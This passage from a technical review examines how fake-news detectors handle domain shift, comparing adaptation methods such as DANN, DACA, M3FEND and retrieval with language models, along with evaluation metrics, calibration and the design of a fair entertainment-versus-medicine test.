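That would lower the 21% for entertainment to about 20% for COVID-19. The actual figure is 64%, so nearly all of the difference is concept shift, at least for this feature.

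The band cannot contain more than about a third of the COVID-19 articles, because it would then hold more fakes than the whole dataset. Concept shift in one feature can also disappear when a detector uses more features. For example, if many COVID-19 fakes were forwarded messages full of exclamation marks, and forwarded messages were usually fake in both domains, a detector that recognised them would face only covariate shift. Covariate shift is also large, with a third of the COVID-19 articles in the lowest band for positive words, compared with 5% of the entertainment articles.

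### Hiding the domain

Adversarial training is a common remedy for covariate shift. It works as follows:

1. A shared layer turns each article's features into a new list of numbers.
2. A label classifier learns from the source articles to predict "real" or "fake" from those numbers.
3. A domain classifier learns to predict whether an article comes from the source or the target. This needs no fact-checking, so unlabelled target articles are enough.
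4. Training adjusts the shared layer to help the label classifier and to make the domain classifier fail.

If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the new numbers look alike across the two domains. The method assumes that similar numbers are also equally likely to indicate a fake in both domains. On the invented website, exclamation marks are as common as in the training data but no longer go with fakes. There would be no difference between the domains to remove, and the detector's accuracy would stay at 50%.

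Label shift can make adversarial training harmful. On the website where only 10% of headlines are fake, 26% of all headlines have an exclamation mark, compared with 50% in the training data. If adversarial training perfectly matched the distribution of the numbers the detector computes from the site's headlines to the distribution for the training headlines, the detector would label half of the site's headlines fake, as it does on its training data. Since only 10% are fake, at least 40% of its verdicts would be wrong, compared with 20% before.

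Mao and colleagues tested DANN, an adversarial detector, on MM-COVID, with labelled entertainment and political news as sources, and it had an F1 score of 0.650. They define F1 for the fake class, but some methods they tested have an average F1 below both their precision and their recall, so the scores are probably macro-averages. A detector that always answered "real" would have a macro-F1 of 0.44.

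### Aligning the labels as well

Their own method, DACA, adds a second part meant to reduce concept shift. It rests on an upper limit for the detector's error in the target domain, where "error" means the average gap between the probability of "fake" that the detector predicts and the true probability given the features. In words, the limit is

target error ≤ source error + feature distance + label disagreement + L × neighbour distance + constant

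Feature distance measures how well a classifier could tell the two domains apart. For the next two terms, each source article is paired with the most similar target article. Label disagreement is the average difference between the paired articles' true probabilities of being fake, and neighbour distance is how far apart the paired articles are. L limits how fast the true probability can change between similar target articles.

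DACA minimises the sum of four losses:

- The first penalises wrong labels on source articles.
- The second is the adversarial loss, which reduces feature distance.
- The third trains a measure of similarity that puts source articles with the same label close together and those with opposite labels far apart.
- The fourth uses this measure to find the most similar target article *c* and the least similar one *d* for each source article *x*. With *p* as the predicted probability of "fake", it adds (p(x) − p(c))² − (p(x) − p(d))².

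Minimising the fourth loss makes predictions similar for similar articles and different for dissimilar ones. Training includes this loss only once the similarity measure is reliable.

The true probabilities in the target domain are unknown, so Mao and colleagues substitute the detector's own predictions. This is a weakness because the fourth loss can fall while the real disagreement stays the same. For example, gossip quoting an unnamed insider might usually be fake, while COVID-19 reports quoting an unnamed nurse are usually true. If the similarity measure pairs them, the loss pushes the detector towards labelling the COVID-19 reports fake.

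In practice, the second part helped. These are average F1 scores on MM-COVID over 25 runs, without any COVID-19 labels:

| Method | Labelled sources | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | Entertainment and politics | 0.650 |
| DACA without the concept part | Entertainment and politics | 0.650 |
| MK-MMD, the best rival | Entertainment and politics | 0.687 |
| DACA | Entertainment and politics | 0.719 |
| DACA | Politics only | 0.692 |
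| DACA | Entertainment only | 0.672 |

Entertainment was slightly less useful than politics as the only source, even though it supplied more than seven times as many articles. DACA also did worse on articles from January to March 2020, the period it was designed for (0.667), than on those from April to June (0.717).

DACA scored 0.757 on the Infodemic dataset, with rumours and Wikipedia-based claims as its training sources. DeBERTa scored only 0.60 on the same dataset after training on a different set of sources, but Llama3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both used zero-shot, did better than DACA.

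### Keeping the domains apart

Hiding the domain also discards information that helps detect fake news within that domain. Silva, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News*, therefore kept both domain-specific and cross-domain information. They built a network from the users who shared each story and the words in its title, then found clusters in the network. They described each story's domain by how strongly the story belonged to each cluster. One half of their model is trained to preserve that description and the other half to hide it, and the model uses both halves to classify the story as real or fake.

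Removing the loss that preserves domain information lowered F1 on PolitiFact from 0.835 to 0.786, while removing the loss that hides it lowered F1 only to 0.815. On GossipCop, which supplied most of the data, neither change lowered F1 by as much as 0.01.

Mixture-of-experts models take the separation further. They contain several small networks, the experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given article. *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced M3FEND, which uses a similar scheme. Separate networks process an article's meaning, emotion and style, and the model combines their outputs in several different proportions. It then uses a memory of earlier articles to estimate which domains the new one resembles, and weights the combinations accordingly. One rumour was that Donald Trump had nearly fainted during a speech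 and might have COVID-19. The platform filed it under politics, but M3FEND rated it 33% politics and 21% health.

M3FEND requires labelled articles from every domain in which it will be used. On a mixture of GossipCop, PolitiFact and COVID-19 news, its overall macro-F1 was 0.852, compared with 0.810 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same mixture. On political news, a RoBERTa model trained only on PolitiFact scored slightly higher than M3FEND (0.858 against 0.848).

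Zhu and colleagues also ran M3FEND for a week in a live detection system, where real items outnumbered fakes by about 300 to 1. It improved F1 by a relative 4.5% over the RoBERTa model already in use, while Silva and colleagues' method did 3.3% worse than RoBERTa. Zhu and colleagues could not publish the absolute scores under company rules, so M3FEND could still be a poor detector despite its relative gain.

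Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that MERMAID, which also combines experts, suffered routing collapse on small datasets, where the router sends almost everything to the same few experts and the others learn very little. Like the other trained methods, MERMAID ranked behind the general language models in the leave-one-dataset-out test.

### Is entertainment harder?

Entertainment and health can be compared under one method using the scores for each domain. All of these detectors were trained on labelled data from both subjects.

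| Method and data | Entertainment | Health or COVID-19 | Health minus entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3FEND, English | 0.824 | 0.939 | 12 points |
| M3FEND, Chinese | 0.932 | 0.946 | 1 point |
| Silva and colleagues, text and sharing | 0.836 | 0.869 | 3 points |
| Silva and colleagues, text only | 0.746 | 0.827 | 8 points |
| Silva and colleagues, sharing only | 0.817 | 0.707 | −11 points |

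In the English data, entertainment is harder than COVID-19 claims for detectors that use text, but GossipCop and the COVID-19 sets were collected by different people under different rules. The Chinese posts all come from one collection, with more consistent labelling. Whatever the subject, Weibo's moderators had ruled on the fake posts and a verification service had checked the real ones. In this collection, the gap between entertainment and medical posts almost disappears. The score for science posts was only 0.829, ten points below entertainment, though the test set had fewer than 50 of them.

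The last two rows suggest that GossipCop's stories are easier to classify from how people share them in the first five hours than from their content, while the reverse holds for COVID-19 news. The COVID-19 set in that study, CoAID, has only 135 fakes, about 34 of them in each test, so a few errors could change the score noticeably.

The subject of the training posts matters more when the target has no labels. Mao and colleagues used DACA to transfer from single subjects in the Chinese collection to its posts about COVID-19. F1 was 0.822 when the source was other health posts, 0.719 for politics, 0.700 for entertainment and 0.666 for military news. Health scored highest even though it had fewer than half as many posts as entertainment. Entertainment therefore transferred poorly to COVID-19 news, but so did politics, and neither result shows that gossip itself is hard to classify.

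### A few labels from the target

Labelling some target articles changes the results more than the choice of method does. DACA's F1 on MM-COVID rose from 0.719 with no labelled COVID-19 articles to 0.838 with 50 and 0.904 with 150. All nine rival methods scored higher with 50 labels than DACA did with none.

*Domain Adaptive Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (Mosallanezhad, Karami and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of those rival methods, REAL-FND. It combines an article, its readers' comments and a record of who shared it into one list of numbers. A fake news classifier and a domain classifier are first trained on these lists. Then a program trained by trial and error changes one number in a list at a time by 0.01, for 20 steps. Its reward rises as the fake news classifier becomes more confident in the correct label and falls as the domain classifier becomes more confident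 in the correct domain.

| Training to test | REAL-FND, source labels only | REAL-FND, with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop to PolitiFact | 0.726 | 0.892 |
| PolitiFact to GossipCop | 0.601 | 0.815 |

The target data that Mosallanezhad and colleagues call "a small portion" is 30% of the target training set, or roughly 1,500 labelled articles. Unlike the first column, the second also includes the effect of the domain classifier. A competing model based on RoBERTa improved about as much with the same labels, rising from 0.704 to 0.876 on PolitiFact, so the trial-and-error program is not essential. A BERT-based model rose only from 0.695 to 0.711, so extra labels evidently do not help every model equally, especially when source articles greatly outnumber them.

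A detector's performance also depends on which articles people label. Silva and colleagues chose articles whose domain descriptions differed widely, so that rare domains were fairly represented. With 10% of the training pool labeled, this raised F1 by 24% on PolitiFact and 27% on CoAID compared with choosing at random.

### Features that travel better

Researchers can look for features whose link with fakery is stable, instead of adjusting a model to each target. Hoy and Koulouri tested five sets of stylistic features, such as sentence length, types of words and punctuation. They added counts of advertisements, external links, Facebook links and Twitter links, which reflect how a page makes money and spreads. They reasoned that many publishers of fake news want clicks and shares, whatever their subject.

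Hoy and Koulouri trained classifiers on about 21,000 NELA articles with publisher-level labels and tested them on links shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had rated individually. A classifier that had only memorised publishers' labels should do badly on this test. The stylistic features, together with the four counts, generalised better than word counts, BERT or a language model. The language model was LLaMA 3.2 with one billion parameters, which is far too small to represent current models.

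The assumption about money is doubtful for entertainment, because an accurate gossip site may carry as many advertisements and share buttons as a dishonest one. Counting them could therefore flag true celebrity stories as fake. The counts also depend on the page rather than the story, so they would change if another site copied the text.

### Retrieving similar examples

To move between domains, *RAAR* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, January 2026) retrieves labelled source articles that resemble each new item in meaning, sentiment or style. Three language-model agents each analyse one kind of resemblance, and a fourth combines their answers. To create training data, a verifier compares the combined answer with the true label and has the agents try again if it is wrong. The corrected chains of reasoning are then used to train a single smaller model, first by imitation and then by rewarding correct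 answers.

RAAR assumes that an article probably has the same label as the articles it resembles. It does not search for facts about the story, so if a new article says that an actor and his wife have separated, RAAR may find several old break-up rumours and their labels, but no statement from this couple.

Liu and colleagues also gave the retrieved examples to general language models without further training. These are F1 scores on two of their datasets: AMTCele, which combines FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity, and COCO, which contains tweets about conspiracy theories.

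| Model | AMTCele, no examples | AMTCele, retrieved examples | COCO, no examples | COCO, retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 0.832 | 0.868 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.537 | 0.755 |

The AMTCele test probably consists of Celebrity's 500 articles, since every accuracy in the results is a multiple of 0.2%. On this test, the examples raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's by similar amounts. On COCO, they raised GPT-4.1's score by 22 points. COCO's three labels separate tweets that promote a conspiracy theory from those merely related to one. A model can hardly guess how the annotators made that distinction, but examples can show it.

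In the same experiments, all five older adaptation methods scored far below either language model given no examples on AMTCele. The best of the five, by Silva and colleagues, scored 0.678. Liu and colleagues report that their own 14-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner on average across three datasets.

Another remedy is to retrieve evidence. Mao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, the three most relevant abstracts from 2,000 randomly chosen papers on coronaviruses. Its F1 on MM-COVID rose from 0.626 to 0.670. Using three labelled COVID-19 articles as examples for every item also raised it to 0.670. This is a weak test of what evidence can add, because so small a collection probably lacked the decisive paper for many articles.

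### Missing rules and missing facts

Unlabelled text cannot show which labelling rule a target uses. Suppose two platforms carry the same articles, but only one counts satire as fake. A method that matches p(x), the distribution of articles, produces the same detector for both, so its accuracies on satire for the two platforms add up to 100%. A few labelled examples from each platform can show whether it counts satire as fake.

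Even a detector that adapts well to a new source learns to reproduce that source's labels, whether or not they are correct. For example, one article that MM-COVID labels fake begins by saying that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now recommends cloth masks in public. The agency did recommend them in April 2020. The false claim may come later in the article, or the label may be wrong, but a detector that adapts well to MM-COVID will learn from the label in either case.

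More labelled examples cannot supply a fact that is missing from the text. Suppose that half of all rumours worded like the one about the actor's separation are true. The true probability of "fake" given the text is then 50%, and a detector that outputs 50% for every such rumour has zero error in the formula that Mao and colleagues use. Even with this perfect adaptation, it is no better than chance at judging whether the rumour about this couple is true. Only information from outside the text, such as a statement from the couple, can improve on that.

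## How to measure robustness across domains

Unfamiliar wording, different labelling rules, missing facts and a smaller share of fakes can each lower a detector's score on a new source. A detector is robust if it keeps most of its performance despite such changes. To measure robustness, researchers have to decide what should differ between the training and test data, and choose a score that doesn't change for unrelated reasons.

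### What each kind of test can show

Random splits remain common. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026), for example, uses 60% of its data for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. As Wan and colleagues note, random division gives every part a similar distribution, so such a test contains no domain shift. The table compares random splitting with the alternatives.

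| Test | What changes | What usually stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual articles | Publishers, topics, period, labelling rule | Rewards shortcuts |
| Split by time | Events and vocabulary | Publishers, labelling rule | House style carries over |
| Split by topic | Subject matter | Period, labelling rule | Topics may have their own publishers |
| Split by publisher | House style | Period, labelling rule | Results depend on the choice of publishers |
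| Cross-dataset test | Potentially everything | Often very little | Cannot identify the cause of a loss |
| Leave-one-dataset-out test | Potentially everything | Often very little | The largest dataset can dominate training |

Cross-dataset and leave-one-dataset-out tests most closely resemble deployment. When a platform applies an old detector to a new kind of post, the subject, publishers, period and text length usually all change at once, and the platform's moderators may also define "fake" differently. Dell'Oglio and colleagues chose such tests for this reason. A split within one dataset changes fewer of these factors, so it is better for finding why a detector fails, but it probably underestimates how much performance drops in deployment.

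Even a controlled split can change several variables at once. When Verma trained classifiers on some ISOT subjects and tested them on others, the subject labels also reflected different publication sections and collection times. The share of fakes also differed, at 12% in the test on new subjects and 46% in the random split.

A split by date can miss a shortcut completely, even though it looks realistic. On later ISOT articles, Verma's word-count classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 after a correction for the share of fakes, the same as on a random split. The shortcut still worked because Reuters kept its house style throughout the period.

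The tuning data can also mislead researchers, who normally tune a detector on articles from the training domain because they have no labels from the new one. In Verma's test on new subjects, DistilBERT had an F1 score of 0.9995 on the tuning articles and 0.26 on the test articles. The tuning score was slightly higher than in the random split, so researchers could not have predicted the failure from it.

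### Six kinds of shift in one collection

In *Yesterday's News*, last revised in November 2025, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova test six kinds of shift separately. They started with 7.2 million articles from the NELA collections for 2017 to 2022, then removed news aggregators, duplicates, broken pages and text in other languages. The resulting dataset, misinfo-general, has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They also masked each article's mentions of its own publisher.

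They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of right and wrong labels. Let TP be the fakes labelled fake, TN the real items labelled real, FP the real items labelled fake, and FN the fakes labelled real. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a detector that gets everything wrong scores −1.

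For each test, they trained little more than the final layers of a DeBERTa model, then compared its MCC on articles similar to its training data with that on the held-out kind. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| Kind of shift | Held-out articles | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on held-out articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
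| Time | Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event | Articles with COVID-19 keywords | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | The least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Political bias | Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Political bias | Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Type of misinformation | Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
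| Type of misinformation | "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

The detector did no worse on COVID-19 articles, even though the pandemic brought many new medical terms. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about COVID-19 much as they wrote about other subjects. DeBERTa lost 37 points on the Infodemic dataset, but the publishers, text length and labelling rule changed along with the subject, so the new subject alone is unlikely to explain the loss. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the keywords used to identify COVID-19 articles included everyday words such as "mask" and "lockdown", which also pick out unrelated articles.

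Most of the drop in performance over time seems to come from one unusual year, 2017. A model trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.47 on articles from 2021 and 0.45 on articles from 2022, about the same as on 2020. Models trained on any other year scored only 0.26 to 0.34 on 2017. The 2017 collection shares few publishers with the later ones, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections matter more than changes in the publishers' style.

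The topic test does not measure how well detectors transfer from entertainment to health news. In the 2020 data, the held-out topics were US local politics, crime, armed conflict and the Biden administration. Entertainment and sports formed one topic, health and COVID-19 another, and both stayed in the training data. A test of transfer between those two would also need to account for label shift, because unreliable publishers wrote 14% of the entertainment and sports articles and 29% of the health articles.

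The two largest drops need a similar allowance for differences in the share of unreliable articles. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the shares of reliable and unreliable articles as roughly equal across their tests, but their F1 scores are inconsistent with that. With right-leaning publishers held out, the detector's F1 on familiar articles was 0.95 for the reliable class and 0.58 for the unreliable class. Those two scores can occur together only if unreliable articles made up about 15% of the total or less. The scores on right-leaning publishers fit an unreliable share of about 60%. The pattern is much the same for "questionable" sources.

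Most of the drop in MCC on right-leaning publishers seems to come from worse detection rather than a change in the share of unreliable articles. The published scores imply that the detector found roughly 46% of the unreliable articles from familiar publishers and 15% of those from right-leaning ones. If only the share of unreliable articles had changed, and the detector's error rates had stayed the same, its MCC would have fallen from 0.56 to about 0.48, not to 0.19. These estimates are approximate because they are based on scores averaged over six years.

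Verhoeven and colleagues also varied the number of publishers in the training data. When they kept only the most prolific publisher in each rating category, the average loss on unseen publishers grew from 0.10 to 0.50, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. GossipCop's real articles also lack variety in their publishers.

### How far publisher labels can be trusted

The labels in misinfo-general are ratings of publishers, not of individual articles. Verhoeven and colleagues assume that a shift that hurts detection of unreliable publishers would also hurt detection of false articles. This assumption is plausible for a change of writing style, but they do not test it against article-level labels.

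To check how well the publisher ratings fit individual articles, researchers read 157 articles from different kinds of publisher and judged 30 of them probably or almost certainly not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from "questionable" or conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers, which supports the ratings. But the sample covered all the unreliable categories, so many articles from unreliable publishers must have looked acceptable on their own. A detector that labelled those articles reliable would be marked wrong even though its answer was reasonable.

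One test of whether the detector merely recognises publishers is to train the same model to name each article's publisher. That model had an MCC of only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for predicting reliability, so memorising individual publishers cannot fully explain the detector's performance. The detector could still have learned to recognise kinds of publisher, such as partisan blogs, without being able to tell one blog from another.

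Misinfo-general is therefore better suited to comparing shifts than to predicting how many false stories a detector would catch. Even the comparison gives large publishers more weight, because the scores count every article equally and the most prolific tenth of publishers wrote 40% to 60% of each year's articles. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the detector did worse on small publishers, so they think the reported drops in performance are probably too small.

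### One detector with two scores

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 in each of two domains with 1,000 items. Half of the items are fake in one domain and a tenth in the other.

| | 50% fake | 10% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes labelled fake | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Real items labelled fake | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
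| MCC | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The detector has not changed, but F1 falls by 25 points and accuracy rises by four. MCC falls by 14 points, and this smaller drop than F1's is one reason Verhoeven and colleagues prefer it. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.85 because it is the average of recall and the share of real items labelled real, neither of which depends on how many fakes there are.

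*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) confirms, across 4,851 combinations of error rates and class shares, that F1 rises with the share of positive cases, MCC is lower when that share is very low or very high, and balanced accuracy does not depend on that share. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) adds the condition that the error rates must stay the same. Balanced accuracy will still fall if a detector makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text, which is what a robustness test should detect.

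Balanced accuracy hides the low precision in the domain where 10% of items are fake, so researchers should also report precision, calculated for the share of fakes a platform expects.

A misleading score can even make a detector appear to lose an ability it never had. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, tested propaganda detectors on English articles about the war in Ukraine, using random, publisher, political and credibility splits. A detector that used only the text had an F1 score of 0.89 on the random split and 0 on unseen publishers. They conclude that it was not robust to changes in the training set.

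A simpler explanation is that the detector gave a single constant answer on each test set, "propaganda" on the random split and "reliable" on unseen publishers. Its accuracies, 79.45% and 20.54% respectively, add up to almost exactly 100%. If each test set was 79.45% propaganda, these constant answers would match both the accuracy and the F1 in each case. The detector had probably learned nothing in either case, and its balanced accuracy would have been 0.50 both times.

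Faye and colleagues claim greater robustness for a second detector, which also uses an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques. Its accuracy did not exceed 79.45% on any split, so it also failed to beat the program that always answers "propaganda". Including that program as a baseline would have taken little effort and exposed the problem.

### Thresholds and calibration under shift

Most detectors output a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as fake. A detector may rank articles well on a new source but have the wrong threshold for it. ROC-AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) argues for using it to compare classifiers.

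A detector can have an excellent ROC-AUC and still be unusable. On the new ISOT subjects, Verma's word-count classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but 30% of the articles it flagged were real. Verma therefore recommends reporting ranking quality together with results at the threshold a platform would use.

Verma also examined why that classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 on the random split to 0.81 on the new subjects. When Verma removed real articles until the share of fakes matched the random split, F1 rose to 0.94, so most of the fall came from label shift. The rest was a real decline in performance, as the reported scores imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%.

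DistilBERT failed mostly because of its threshold. It labelled about 77% of the real articles on new subjects as fake, which gave it an F1 score of 0.26. The best possible threshold would have raised the score to 0.80, but choosing it requires labelled articles on the new subjects, which a platform with a new source may not have.

Calibration is a related property. A detector is well calibrated if, among articles it gives an 80% chance of being fake, about 80% are fake. To check this, researchers can group articles by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its actual share of fakes.

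Label shift spoils calibration in a predictable way. If fakes and real items each look as they did before, the correct odds of "fake" are

new odds = old odds × (new odds of a fake overall / old odds of a fake overall)

In the exclamation-mark example, 80% of the marked headlines in the training data were fake, which is odds of 4 to 1. Half of all training headlines were fake (odds of 1), compared with a tenth on the label-shift website (odds of 1/9). The correct odds for a marked headline on that website are therefore 4 × (1/9) / 1 = 0.44, or a probability of 31%. A detector that kept reporting 80% would greatly overestimate this probability. A platform that knew the share of fakes on the website could correct the error without labelling any headlines.

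This correction cannot fix concept shift. The concept-shift website has the same share of fakes as the training data, so the formula leaves the prediction at 80%, although only half of the marked headlines are fake.

### A fair test of gossip against medicine

A useful comparison of entertainment and medical content would hold the other differences between them as constant as possible. It could work as follows:

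1. Collect claims on both subjects from the same months, all newer than the tested models' training data. Use outlets that cover both subjects where possible, and do not select claims for being easy to check.
2. Have one team label both sets under one written rule. The labels are "true", "false" and "unverified", which applies when the public evidence available by a fixed date does not settle the claim. Satire gets a separate label.
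3. From the settled claims, choose equal numbers of true and false ones on each subject, with similar text lengths.
4. Keep publishers apart, so that none appears in both training and test data, and keep all reports of the same story on one side.
5. Give every claim verifier the same search tool, number of documents and cut-off date for both subjects. The collection should include court records and public statements as well as scientific papers.
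6. Train each system on entertainment and on medicine separately, then test both versions on both subjects. Tune them only on data from the subject they were trained on.

Researchers should record how many claims on each subject remain unverified before they match the rest. If they discarded the unverified claims without counting them, they would remove the difference that makes gossip seem hard.

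Using the same outlets for entertainment stories and for scientific and medical ones would prevent differences in house style from being mistaken for differences in subject. Ideally, each outlet would supply both true and false stories. Verma suggests collecting articles that an outlet later corrected or retracted, because they share the style of its accurate ones. However, these articles may differ from deliberate fabrications, so results from them may not apply to fabricated stories.

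The test claims need to be new because language models may have memorized old ones. On 28,000 articles from misinfo-general, Verhoeven and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning model had an MCC of 0.52, compared with 0.41 for their trained detector. Its written reasoning often referred to the reputations of publishers and people named in the text. They warn that this mixes general rules with prior knowledge, so the score probably overstates how well the model would do on unfamiliar news. The evidence also needs a fixed cut-off date, because a verifier that searched the web months later might find a fact-check of the test claim.

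Even with equal access to evidence in both domains, a search may find five trials for a drug claim and only a publicist's denial for an entertainment rumour. The test should preserve that difference. Claim-only baselines would show whether models can predict the labels from the claims' wording alone, and runs with gold evidence would show how much imperfect retrieval reduces performance.

Matching also makes the test less realistic. If most medical rumours are short posts and most gossip comes in long articles, a test on texts of equal length leaves out much of what a platform receives. Researchers could run the same systems on an unmatched sample as well. A performance gap between domains that appears only in the unmatched sample would come from length, publishers or the share of fakes rather than subject.

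### Reading the results

The results below are invented to illustrate such a test. Public evidence could not settle 550 of the 1,000 sampled claims about entertainment and 300 of the 1,000 about medicine. The matched test then used 200 true and 200 false claims on each subject. Balanced accuracy counts an "unverified" answer to a settled claim as an error. The rows below the drop are for systems trained on the other subject.

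| Result | Article classifier, entertainment | Article classifier, medical | Claim verifier, entertainment | Claim verifier, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, trained on the same subject | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy, trained on the other subject | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Drop | 12 points | 23 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| True claims labelled false | 41% | 22% | 8% | 7% |
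| Unsettled claims labelled "unverified" | 6% | 5% | 70% | 72% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 24 points | 24 points | 5 points | 5 points |

The article classifier does equally badly on entertainment and medical claims when it is trained on the other subject. Its score drops more on medical claims because it scored higher on them when trained on medical data, and a shortcut in that data could have produced the higher score. The larger drop is therefore not enough to show that medical claims are harder for the classifier.

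The classifier also makes different errors in the two domains, despite the equal scores. It labels 41% of true entertainment claims false, nearly twice the rate for medicine, but it misses more of the false claims in medicine. Evaluations should also report false positives by genre within each subject, because true stories vary in tone and evidence, as the comparison of gossip with hard news in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* showed.

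The claim verifier scores 0.77 in its worst domain, and the article classifier scores 0.64 in its own. The worst-domain score matters more than the average for a platform that does not know what it will receive. The verifier's confidence is close to its accuracy, so an editor could use it to decide which claims to check by hand. The classifier's confidence would be a poor guide, because it is about as high for wrong answers as the verifier's is for right ones.

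In this invented example, entertainment claims are harder to verify because fewer of them can be settled. The verifier is about equally accurate on settled claims from both subjects. If the matched claims are typical, it would give a correct "true" or "false" verdict on about 35% of all sampled entertainment claims (0.45 × 0.77) and 55% of the medical ones (0.70 × 0.79).

Confidence intervals show which of these differences could be chance. With 200 true claims on each subject, the 95% interval is about 34% to 48% for the false-positive rate of 41%, and about 16% to 28% for the rate of 22%. The classifier's scores of 0.64 and 0.65 are each uncertain by nearly 0.05 either way, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

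Researchers often calculate confidence intervals for a detector's score by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate the score. Verma did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This method treats every item as independent, but a detector that misclassifies one report of a rumour will probably misclassify other reports of it too. Drawing whole stories or publishers instead of single items would give wider, more realistic intervals. This matters in practice because the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured on unseen publishers varied widely depending on which publishers they held out.

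### Small drops and chosen averages

A drop in a detector's score is meaningful only alongside the two scores that produced it, because a detector that has learned nothing can appear perfectly robust. In the experiments of Dell'Oglio and colleagues, leaving the Celebrity dataset out of training lowered a neural network's score on it from 0.54 to 0.50 and DeBERTa's from 0.82 to 0.65. DeBERTa had the larger drop but was the better detector both times.

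An inflated in-domain score exaggerates the drop on new data. If a detector scores 0.99 by recognising Reuters articles, its drop on another dataset partly reflects the loss of that shortcut rather than its ability to judge news. Two detectors with the same score on new text can have very different drops because one trained on a more flawed dataset. Removing known shortcuts before the in-domain test would make the drops more comparable, although much can remain, as in Verma's attempt to clean ISOT.

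A system's average score depends on which datasets researchers include. Usmanova and colleagues scored two claim verifiers with the AVeriTeC competition's measure, which accounts for how well the retrieved evidence matches the annotators' evidence. On AVeriTeC, AIC CTU scored 0.54 and SANCTUARY 0.22. On ClimateCheck, AIC CTU scored 0 and SANCTUARY 0.46. SANCTUARY leads by 0.37 to 0.27 when averaged over all four datasets in the study, but a researcher could name either system the winner by choosing the datasets. The choice of measure also matters, since SANCTUARY wins even on AVeriTeC when the systems are scored by macro-F1.

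A worst-domain score avoids averaging but still depends on which datasets are included. Adding a dataset can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and one badly labelled dataset can determine it for every system. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, no method scored above 0.58 on Fakes, the dataset about the war in Syria. If every method's worst score came from Fakes, the comparison would reflect that dataset more than the methods. Researchers can limit their freedom to choose domains and measures by naming both before they run the test, then publishing the result for every domain.
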